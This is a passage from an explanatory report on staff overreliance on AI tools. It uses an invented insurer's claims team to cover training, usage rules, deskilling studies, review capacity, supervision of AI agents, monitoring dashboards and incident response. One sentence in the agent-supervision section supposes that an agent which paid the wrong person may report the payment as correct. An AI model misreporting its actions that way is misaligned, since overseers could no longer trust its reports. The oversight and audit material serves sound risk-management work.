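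Practice with errors might work partly because people find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance to a language model's accuracy over a small number of questions. Ordinary work rarely provides such prompt feedback, but a training session can. The insurer's trainer should therefore show handlers the correct summary immediately after each exercise, including those where they rejected a summary that was right.

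There is still little direct evidence on language models. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, but does not test this. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model for a science task, at least in the short term. The workshop aimed to teach practical habits as well as facts about AI. Even the 20-hour course that the physicians in Pakistan took did not fully protect them from flawed advice.

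### Measuring what a course achieved

A quiz at the end of a course tests what staff know, but not whether they will over-rely on an AI system a month later when they have a queue of claims to process. Students in Bahner's experiment knew that the aid could fail, but most of those who had only been told so missed the first failure. For much the same reason, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* recommends measuring behaviour as well as asking people about themselves.

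The invented insurer could train half of its ten handlers in October and the other half in January, and give everyone the same planted-error test in December. If the trained handlers catch more errors without rejecting more correct summaries, the session probably helped. Testing the October group again in March would show whether the benefit had faded. With five people in each group, one unusually careful handler could distort the result, so it is only a rough guide.

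The session is cheap enough to justify on weak evidence. Training ten handlers for 90 minutes takes 15 hours of staff time, which costs £450 at £30 an hour. Handlers miss 60 errors a month at an average cost of £80 each, so the session pays for itself if it prevents six misses. The examples need no extra preparation because the audit team already has them from comparing summaries with files. The insurer should not raise the catch rate in its risk register just because everyone attended.

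### Rules for staff

Staff also need written rules, because training alone can't tell them which tools their employer allows. Many employers have been slow to provide them. Sahadi's *How to avoid getting into trouble when using AI at work* (2025) cites a survey by the law firm Littler of 349 professionals at US companies. It found that 38% of the companies had a specific policy on employees' use of AI, 13% had guidelines and 19% relied on existing policies. According to Sahadi, a good policy lists the permitted tools, the conditions for using them and the possible penalties for misuse.

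A rule that says only "always check AI output" treats meeting notes and a £240,000 fire claim alike. Staff who can't check everything will then decide for themselves what to skip. It is better to match the check to the harm that an error could do, as the invented insurer might in this policy:

| Use | Allowed? | Check | What the handler records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of team meetings | Yes | Someone who attended reads them | Nothing |
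| Draft decision letters | Yes | Compare the decision, amount and policy wording with the file | That AI drafted the letter |
| Summaries of most claims | Yes | None required, but auditors check a sample | That the handler used a summary |
| Summaries of the 500 riskier files | Yes | Compare with the file for three minutes | Which facts the handler checked |
| Summaries of the 40 largest claims | Only after the handler has read the file and made a decision | Read the whole file, about 20 minutes | The first and final decisions |
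| Translating repair invoices | No; use the approved translator | | |
| Judging whether a claimant is lying | No | | |

Under the row for most claims, nobody will check about 1,500 summaries a month against their files. This will make some managers uncomfortable, but those summaries contain only about 20 of the 100 errors, and checking them all would cost more than it saved. The insurer can also see the risk it is taking, which it couldn't do if the rule required checks that everyone skipped.

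Sahadi advises employees to tell their managers whenever they use AI in their work, though few will do so if they are reprimanded for it. Disclosure matters most when someone else will rely on the result. For example, an investigator who knows that a chatbot suggested a fraud referral can look for independent evidence. But a label such as "AI-assisted" soon appears on everything and no longer informs the reader. A useful note also describes what was checked, for example "AI summary; earlier claims and date of loss checked against the file".

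### Personal responsibility

Most employers hold staff responsible for work they produce with AI, with good reason. Sahadi tells employees that nobody will excuse them for false information a chatbot made up. The claims handler who sends a letter is often the last person who can stop a mistake, and a manager can't retrain or dismiss a tool. If nobody is held responsible for an unchecked summary, a handler with forty claims to clear has little reason to check it against the file.

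Paying people and giving them feedback may also reduce overreliance. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, this roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, though they still accepted more than half of them.

Holding people personally responsible for following a rule is unfair, and probably ineffective, when they can't do what it requires. The two compulsory file checks in the invented insurer's policy take about 38 hours a month. If the policy instead required a three-minute comparison for all 2,000 summaries, but managers still set aside only 25 hours a month for it, handlers could check only 500 files and would break the rule on the other 1,500, however hard they worked. The insurer could then blame a handler for any error someone found, while the managers who set the timetable would appear to have done their job.

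Government Communications warns that, besides time, people need relevant expertise and either the authority or the confidence to challenge an AI system's output.

The insurer should hold each person responsible for what that person controls. A handler should answer for using a banned tool, or for recording a check she had time to do but skipped. Her manager should answer for whether she had enough time, and whoever bought the tool should answer for knowing its error rate. Before blaming a handler for a missed error, the insurer should ask whether she had been told about that kind of error, could open the original file, had time to read it and could reject the summary without penalty. If any answer is no, disciplining her will probably not prevent the next error. Two handlers with the same workload and training may still behave very differently, and one who repeatedly falsifies checks is responsible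 for that choice.

### Targets for using AI

An employer can undermine its own rules by rewarding staff for using AI. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* cites a September 2025 survey by AI Resume Builder, in which 58% of 1,295 companies required some employees to use AI tools. According to a leaked memo, the consulting firm Accenture linked AI use to eligibility for promotion. Meta reportedly planned to track developers' AI use in performance reviews, though a spokesperson said the company assessed the tools' impact rather than how much people used them.

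Employers have reasonable motives for requiring staff to use AI. They have paid for the tools, and some staff avoid them out of habit, which is a form of underreliance. Requiring approved tools can also draw people away from unapproved ones. But Joshua Brown, a security executive, told IT Brew that staff may use AI improperly just to get a good review. He did not understand what a target such as 40 hours of AI use a month meant, and suggested that leaders specify the results they want.

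A usage target can conflict with checking. Of the invented team's 2,000 monthly summaries, 1,900 are right. If managers wanted handlers to use 97% of summaries unchanged, handlers would have to accept 1,940, including at least 40 wrong ones. Handlers who caught every error would use only 95% unchanged and miss the target. Even counting how often people open the tool gives handlers a reason to request summaries of claims they could decide from a one-page form.

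The insurer could instead measure correct decisions per hour, using audited samples to establish which decisions were correct. That would reward handlers for using the tool only where it saves time. Companies presumably count logins because it costs less.

### Deskilling among doctors

Overreliance can also develop slowly. In the first year with a new tool, a team may check its output well because everyone remembers how to do the work without it. Five years later, the experienced staff may be out of practice, and the newer staff may never have learned to do the work themselves.

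The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and some use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study of four centres in Poland by Budzyń and co-authors. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before or after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

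That is a worrying fall in a measure that matters to patients. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the patients in the two periods, or between seasons, could explain some or all of it.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas, which have to be identified by a laboratory test.

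| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors do not appear to have kept their improvement after losing the AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before the doctors had the AI and after they lost it (an odds ratio of 1.03). The group's unadjusted average was higher afterwards because some doctors with low detection rates performed few colonoscopies in the last period.

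The trial does not rule out deskilling either. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors work without AI again. If so, the Polish study is the better guide for most offices, where people use AI for some tasks but not others on the same day. Neither study involved language models, and spotting a polyp on a screen is a different skill from noticing that a claim file is incomplete.

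### Skills that people never learn

New staff have a different problem, because they still have to learn the skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning in an experiment connected with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They recruited 52 programmers who knew the Python programming language but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete answers to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

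The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

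The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin suggest that participants without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and solved their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may have been more interested in learning.

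The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so some of the gap might close with months of use. The results show that people learned less about a new tool, not that they lost skills they already had. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could, as many workplaces do, and this probably encouraged them to delegate to the AI.

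### Practice without the tool

When AI takes over a task, an organisation only has to preserve the skills that staff need to check the tool, handle cases it does badly and keep working when it is unavailable. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact syntax of code to matter less than reading code and finding its faults. The invented insurer can likewise let handlers forget how to write a neat summary, but they must still know what a complete file contains.

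Regular unaided practice is the most obvious way to protect staff's skills. If each of the ten handlers decided five claims a month without a summary, and each claim took 12 minutes longer than usual, the practice would take ten extra hours a month and cost the insurer £300. Neither colonoscopy study tested such a routine. The Norwegian results fit the idea that returning to unaided work restores skill, but Pedersen and colleagues had no comparison group that kept using AI throughout.

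The insurer could use the practice claims to check for deskilling, but this would take a long time with ordinary claims. If unaided handlers got 3% of decisions wrong at first and 6% later, the insurer would need about 750 claims from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 50 claims a month, collecting them would take 15 months for each period. Difficult closed claims would work better. If handlers got 20% of those wrong at first and 40% later, about 80 from each period would be enough.

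Staff may use AI during unaided practice even when told not to. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about 25% did so even after the researchers had made the instructions stricter. These were paid online participants, not employees, but a handler with a target to meet would be similarly tempted. The insurer should switch off summaries for the practice claims and reduce that day's target.

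Outage drills can test whether an organisation has enough staff to work without an AI tool, as well as whether those staff have kept their skills. Government Communications recommends planning for periods without the tool and keeping a record of critical skills, but gives no evidence on how well drills work. The invented insurer could turn the tool off for one morning each quarter. If each claim takes 12 minutes longer without the tool, a month without it would require 400 extra hours, more than two full-time employees could provide. The insurer might find that it no longer employs enough handlers to cover an outage, even if they are all still competent.

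Protected learning tasks for juniors have the most direct support. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI, and those without it learned more. The experiment did not follow participants into jobs supervising AI, so the benefit for catching errors there remains an inference. A new handler at the insurer could decide her first 100 claims from the files alone, then write her own summary of the next 50 before seeing the tool's version. Comparing the two summaries would show her early on what the tool tends to leave out. She could still ask a chatbot what a policy term means, as long as she checks the answer against the policy.

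## Human review and monitoring in daily use

Even a well-trained reviewer will miss errors if she has too little time, or if everything on her screen comes from the AI system she is checking. Some researchers argue that human review does little good, because people accept wrong output and reject correct output. Review improves accuracy only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil, and an organisation can't tell whether they do by counting the changes they make.

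### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs all three conditions that Government Communications sets: enough time, relevant expertise, and the authority or psychological safety to challenge the output. An experienced claims handler with enough time can't prevent a wrong refusal if only her manager may change the decision, and a newcomer with full authority may not notice the error.

Organisations still need these conditions when they add a second reviewer. Government Communications warns that a second assessment of job applications can become a "tick box" exercise, which could embed a biased tool's scores in an employer's recruitment. A second assessor who sees the same score and the same plausible rationale as the first will probably agree.

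Reviewers may also have less authority in practice than on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding an AI system should not harm a person's career where managers measure throughput. In the invented claims team, a handler who rejects a summary might need another ten minutes to work from the file, so she settles fewer claims that day. If her bonus depends on the number she settles, she has a financial incentive to accept the summary.

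A reviewer also needs evidence other than the AI's own account, because an AI's summary and the explanation that accompanies it can contain the same mistake. An insurance claims handler checking an AI summary, for example, needs the claim form, the policy and the claims history, preferably open beside the summary.

Reviewers also can't catch errors in outputs they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs an organisation sends for review. Suppose the invented insurer sent handlers only the summaries that the tool marked as uncertain, and the tool didn't mark 50 of the 100 wrong ones. The handlers would miss those 50 however carefully they worked. Choosing files by their length and the claimant's history is safer, because neither depends on the tool's confidence.

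### How many hours review takes

An organisation can calculate the time it needs for review from the volume of work:

hours needed = (outputs to check × minutes per check + errors found × minutes per correction) ÷ 60

The invented insurer's two compulsory checks, on the 500 riskier files and the 40 largest claims, take about 38 hours a month. If handlers find 64 errors in the riskier files and spend ten minutes correcting each one, that adds almost 11 hours. The total is about 49 hours a month, or about five for each of the ten handlers. Unless their manager lowers the target for settled claims to match, they will not have time for this work.

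A monthly average can also hide busy weeks. Checking the riskier files normally takes about six hours a week, but a storm that tripled the number of claims would raise this to about 17. The insurer should decide in advance whether it will borrow staff, delay some payments or suspend particular checks. Otherwise, handlers will probably shorten every check, including those on the claims where a mistake would do the most harm.

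A software company had a longer-lasting version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer with the help of AI, and the company reached it in ten months. The total volume of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

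| Share of proposed code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, because a reviewer may read good code closely and have nothing to add. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the company may have lost little by reviewing less. But He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reversals misses many defects and reveals little about how easy the code will be to maintain. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, so its experience may not be typical.

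If the invented insurer's riskier files and checking hours grew in the same proportions, the time for each check would fall from three minutes to about a minute and a half. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output, with targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly. They also advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may go through without human review, as the insurer already does for the 1,500 files that handlers need not check.

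### The case against human review

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do this, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe to use.

His evidence shows that human reviewers can fail by deferring too much or by overriding at the wrong times. Police in London overestimated threefold how often a live facial recognition system's matches were correct. American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

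Green also objects to policies that treat frequent overrides as a sign of healthy oversight. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they expect staff to correct it constantly, they should improve it or stop using it. Staff who override it at the wrong times will only add their own errors to the algorithm's.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, and otherwise serves no purpose. An insurer faces the same objection if it says its AI summaries "only inform" its handlers. If the summaries save time, handlers must be relying on them for something, and the insurer should know what that is.

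Experiments on people working with AI offer some support for Green's doubts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, using standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone in that experiment, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

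People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
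| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, this is worrying for employers, who tend to buy AI for work it does better than their staff.

Generative AI has not changed the average pattern either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with generative AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the small minority of results that included a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors could have affected both figures.

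### When review adds value

The strongest reply is that most of these experiments did not test a well-designed review step. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made every final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. An insurer that checks 500 selected files against independent evidence is closer to this divided arrangement. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain this.

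The experiments may also be a poor guide to everyday oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, observes that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. This weakens the case for review as much as the case against it.

In a more realistic setting, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that gave citations for its findings to people checking court files in cases where the defendant had not responded. Reviewers who used it were 6.0% more accurate on average than unassisted reviewers and took over 25% less time for each legal requirement. This supports giving reviewers AI with good citations, but it does not show that they improve on the AI's own answers.

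*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that some judges made better decisions than an algorithm recommended. Extra information helped a statistical model predict these judges' decisions, but not those of the judges who did worse than the algorithm. This suggests that the better judges used something the algorithm lacked. An employer could look for the same ability in its own staff, for example by testing which handlers are best at large fire claims.

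The dispute comes down to a comparison that an organisation can make for itself. Review improves accuracy if:

error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of right outputs spoiled

Spoiling means turning a right output into a wrong one. A reviewer who needlessly rejects a summary but then reaches the right decision from the file has wasted time, but this doesn't count as spoiling. Suppose the hypothetical handlers review every summary, correct 40% of the errors and spoil 1% of the right summaries.

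| What handlers review | Errors corrected | Right summaries spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 summaries, 5% wrong | 40 | 19 |
| All 2,000 summaries from a better tool, 2% wrong | 16 | About 20 |
| Only the 500 riskier summaries from the better tool, 32 of them wrong | About 13 | About 5 |

With the better tool, reviewing every file does slightly more harm than good, as the critics would predict, but reviewing only the riskier files still helps. At these rates, review improves accuracy only where more than about 2.4% of outputs are wrong. The comparison treats every error as equally serious, so the insurer may still want someone to read a £240,000 fire claim even if errors in such claims are very rare.

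An organisation may also involve a person for reasons other than average accuracy. The law may require it, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act will for high-risk systems, and a claimant may reasonably want to explain her circumstances to someone who can act on them. But neither reason justifies assuming that the person will catch errors.

Green doesn't propose abandoning human oversight, but he wants government agencies to justify each use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they start. A company has no equivalent of public approval, but its risk manager can require the results of a planted-error test before counting human review as a control. This meets most of Green's objection and keeps the checks that work.

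### Supervising AI agents

Some staff now supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps themselves. An insurer's agent might read a claim, order a repair estimate, draft a letter and issue the payment. The insurer can require the agent to ask permission before each step, but people who receive hundreds of requests soon stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

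Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

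These figures should be read with some caution. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the decline, but testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

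A 97% approval rate is not in itself evidence of overreliance. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A perfect supervisor would approve the other 995, or 99.5%. A supervisor who approved 970 would have refused at least 25 safe requests and could still have approved all five dangerous ones. The test with a planted command is much better evidence, because it measures what people do when they should refuse.

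A user can also have good reason to approve an agent's commands without reading them. If a programmer runs an agent on a disposable copy of her code, and the agent can't access anything else, she can delete the copy when something goes wrong. Checking each command would take her longer than recovering from most mistakes.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something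 goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Users who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

A supervisor can also notice that an agent has misunderstood the task more easily from a plan than from a single command. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste.

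At the invented insurer, the more approvals handlers must give, the less attention each one can get. If the agent took 12 steps on each of 2,000 claims a month and asked permission every time, handlers would receive 24,000 requests. At 15 seconds each, answering them would take 100 hours. If the agent asked only before sending a letter or a payment, handlers could spend 90 seconds on each of 4,000 requests in the same 100 hours, which would let them compare the amount and the claimant's bank details with the file.

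The insurer would need other controls for the remaining steps. It could stop the agent from changing policy records, make the agent's actions reversible where possible, and have auditors examine a sample of completed claims. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research in which delegating only some steps, or adding deliberate pauses, changed how much people relied on an agent. Auditors should use the payment system's own records, because an agent that paid the wrong person may report the payment as correct.

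National Law Review advises employers to decide who supervises each agent and what that supervision involves. It says the employee who gave the agent the task is responsible for its mistakes. That is reasonable only if she can see what the agent is doing, stop it and undo its actions. An insurance employee who receives a finished claim and an "Approve" button is reviewing the agent's work, and the insurer should give her the time and evidence any reviewer needs.

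### What to monitor

Review can deteriorate after a good start, so an organisation has to keep measuring it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. Six indicators cover most of what a manager needs to know:

- The override rate is the share of all AI outputs that people reject or change.
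- Review time is how long a person spends on an output before deciding.
- Source checks are the share of outputs for which the reviewer opened the original evidence.
- The audited error rate is the share of outputs that auditors find to be wrong when they compare a random sample with the evidence.
- The planted-error catch rate is the result of a planted-error test, which the organisation repeats regularly.
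- Complaints are the cases in which a customer or colleague reports a wrong decision that someone then traces to an AI output.

Like the agreement rate, the override rate is easy to collect but is a poor measure of overreliance by itself. Suppose the handlers correct 20 of 2,000 summaries in a month, an override rate of 1%, and every correction is right. They caught 20% of the errors if 100 summaries were wrong, but 40% if only 50 were. The override rate is the same in both cases, and only an audit can show which catch rate is correct.

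A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 2% to 1%, the tool may have improved, or handlers may have stopped checking. A fall in the audited error rate would support the first explanation, and a fall in source checks would support the second. If neither has changed, handlers may be opening the files but missing more errors, which a planted-error test could reveal.

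A minimum override rate would be a mistake. If only 2% of summaries are wrong, a handler who has to reject 5% must reject some good ones. Green notes that some data protection guidance treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Very frequent agreement is still a good reason to investigate.

Review times also need careful interpretation. An expert may need only 40 seconds to check a two-page file. A review recorded as 20 minutes may include time when the handler was away with the file open. Complaints arrive late and reveal few overpayments, but they are still worth tracking because a claimant may know something missing from both the summary and the file.

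### A sample dashboard

The dashboard below is for the fictional claims team. It adds a seventh indicator, the hours available for checking, because this can show a shortage of time before reviewers start missing errors.

| Indicator | Owner | How often | Threshold | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking hours | Head of claims operations | Weekly | Fewer hours available than the week's files require | Lower the settlement target or bring in staff |
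| Review time | Team leader | Weekly | More than 20% of checks on riskier files take under a minute | Ask handlers why and look at their workload |
| Source checks | Team leader | Weekly | Handlers open the claims history for fewer than 95% of riskier files | Find out whether time, access or screen layout is the obstacle |
| Override rate | Head of claims operations | Monthly | Up or down by half compared with the previous three months | Compare it with source checks and order an extra audit |
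| Complaints | Complaints manager | Monthly | Three upheld complaints traced to summaries, or one wrong payment above £10,000 | Look for the same error in similar claims |
| Audited error rate | Head of audit | Quarterly, and after any change of model | 30 or more errors in 400 summaries | Tell the supplier and check more files |
| Planted-error catch rate | Risk manager | Quarterly | Below 76% on riskier files | Repeat the test; if the rate is below 60%, add a second reviewer at once |

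Some of these thresholds are judgements that the insurer should revise once it has a few months of figures, but it can calculate others. If the true error rate stayed at the 5% that auditors found in September, a threshold of 21 errors would raise a false alarm in about 44% of audits, and people would soon ignore the alarms. A threshold of 30 would raise a false alarm in only about 2% of audits, and would still detect a rise in the error rate to 10% about 96% of the time. An audit of this size takes about 27 hours at four minutes a file, so the insurer does it quarterly.

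The 76% threshold is based on the insurer's willingness to tolerate losses of up to £30,000 a year from missed errors. At an average cost of £80 each, that allows about 31 missed errors a month. Handlers miss about 12 of the 20 errors in the files they don't have to check, so they can miss at most 19 of the 80 errors in the riskier files. They must therefore catch at least 61 of those 80, or 76%.

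A single test result between 60% and 76% is too imprecise to justify drastic action. If the true catch rate were 80%, a test with 40 planted errors would produce a result below 76% more than a quarter of the time. The risk manager should therefore repeat the test before concluding that checking has got worse. A result below 60% would almost never occur by chance if the true rate were 80%, so the insurer can act on it immediately.

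Each threshold needs an owner who can carry out the first action. The team leader can ask why handlers are rushing, but if they are short-staffed, she has to pass the problem to the head of claims operations. Someone also has to look at the dashboard as a whole, because a worrying combination, such as a steady error rate with falling source checks, may not cross any single threshold.

### Staff privacy and gamed targets

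Review times and file openings show how individual people work. Where an employer can link these records to a person, data protection law in the EU and the UK treats them as personal data. The insurer should therefore discuss the records with staff beforehand, as it would discuss a planted-error test.

Monitoring should collect no more data than it needs. At an insurer, for example, the software can record that a handler opened the claims history without recording every click or keystroke. Team leaders can work from weekly totals for the team, while a few auditors have access to individual records and delete them after a fixed period. Even totals can identify someone in a team of ten if the dashboard separates results by type of claim and only one handler deals with subsidence.

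Privacy also affects how reliable the figures are. Handlers who expect managers to use review times against them can leave files open until three minutes have passed. Most of the other indicators are equally easy to manipulate. For example, a handler can raise her override rate by changing a comma, and a manager can reduce the number of complaints by making it harder to complain.

He and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their results suggest that a target can mislead even without open cheating. They looked for signs that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to reach the company's target, and found that the typical change had instead grown from 35 lines to 61. The increase in output seems to have been real, but the company's measure didn't record the decline in human review.

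The insurer can limit gaming by using review times, source checks and override rates only to decide what to investigate, and not to set pay or discipline staff. Audits and planted-error tests are harder to manipulate if the people who run them don't report to the head of claims operations. The insurer should monitor managers as well as handlers. If the head of claims reclassified 200 of the 500 riskier files as ordinary, the team would save ten hours a month and its source checks would probably look better. Any change to the list of files that handlers must check should therefore need the risk manager's approval.

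## Escalating and handling an incident

When staff have acted on a wrong AI output, the organisation has to stop the error spreading, correct the decision and find out whether it made the same mistake elsewhere. It should decide who will do each task before anything goes wrong, because there may be little time afterwards. In one Australian case from 2025, a journalist told a client about invented references, and the client wanted an explanation from its consultants by the end of the day.

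### What to escalate, and to whom

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority to stop, correct or report the problem. Most errors don't need it. Handlers in the hypothetical claims team correct dozens of summaries a month, and a manager who received an urgent message about each one would soon stop reading them. Ordinary corrections can go into a log, but four kinds of event should be escalated.

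| Trigger | Example from the invented team | Who receives it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful accepted error | The insurer refuses a valid claim because of a wrong summary | Head of claims operations, with a copy to the risk manager | Within an hour |
| Near miss | A cashier happens to notice a wrong amount after a handler has approved it | Named person on the audit team | By the end of the next working day |
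| Breached monitoring threshold | Handlers skip too many source checks | The indicator's owner, then the head of claims if the first action fails | The same day |
| Staff member who feels unable to challenge an output | A team leader tells a handler to approve a summary she doubts | Risk manager | Before the decision takes effect, or within two days if it already has |

The time limits are judgements about how quickly harm could grow. Each recipient needs a deputy, or an urgent report may have to wait until the recipient returns from holiday.

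A near miss is an error that got past the person who should have caught it and did no harm only because of luck or a later check. Near misses are worth reporting because the next such error may cause harm. Reports that someone is discouraging a challenge go to the risk manager, because the person discouraging it may be the handler's own manager.

People who find it hard to object often do so too gently. Government Communications retells a story from a popular science book about a junior pilot who kept hinting that his plane was low on fuel but never used the word "emergency". The captain understood too late, and the plane crashed. A handler who asks "Are we happy with this one?" may think she has objected when her manager has heard only small talk. The invented insurer could agree on a phrase, such as "I'm holding this claim", that requires the manager to delay the decision until someone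 has read the file.

### The first day

Suppose the invented insurer refuses to pay a claimant £14,000 for flood damage because an AI summary listed her flood cover as lapsed. Her file contains an old policy schedule and a renewed one, and the tool took the end date from the old one. The insurer's rules did not require a check on this file, so the handler relied on the summary. A week later the claimant phones with her renewed policy in front of her.

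The head of claims first stops all use of the summary, including copies in letters, notes and other systems. Government Communications gives an invented example of an analyst who pastes unchecked AI text into a briefing, which colleagues then cite before anyone finds the error. Switching off the whole tool would add about 400 hours of work a month, so she suspends it only for files with more than one policy schedule. If she didn't yet know what kind of file was affected, a wider pause would be safer.

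An auditor then saves the original summary, the instructions given to the tool, the model version, the claim file and the log of what the handler opened. This has to happen before anyone asks for a new summary, because a language model may give a different answer and the new text may replace the old. Good records also keep an organisation from giving a false account of its actions. West Midlands Police gave a false account when its chief constable told MPs that the force did not use AI.

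A different handler decides the claim again from the file, without the summary, and the insurer pays. The claimant shouldn't have to wait for the investigation to finish. The insurer tells her that it relied on an AI-written summary with the wrong date and that nobody checked it. This is more useful to her than "an administrative error", because she might want to question other decisions made in the same way. The insurer also warns the other handlers that day, since one of them may be about to accept the same mistake, and sends the supplier an example without personal details.

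### Searching past files

The tool has written 12,000 summaries in the past six months. An auditor compares a random sample of 300 with their files, which takes 20 hours, and finds no other wrong cover date. It would be tempting to stop there, but a clean sample leaves room for a surprising number of errors:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ files sampled = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

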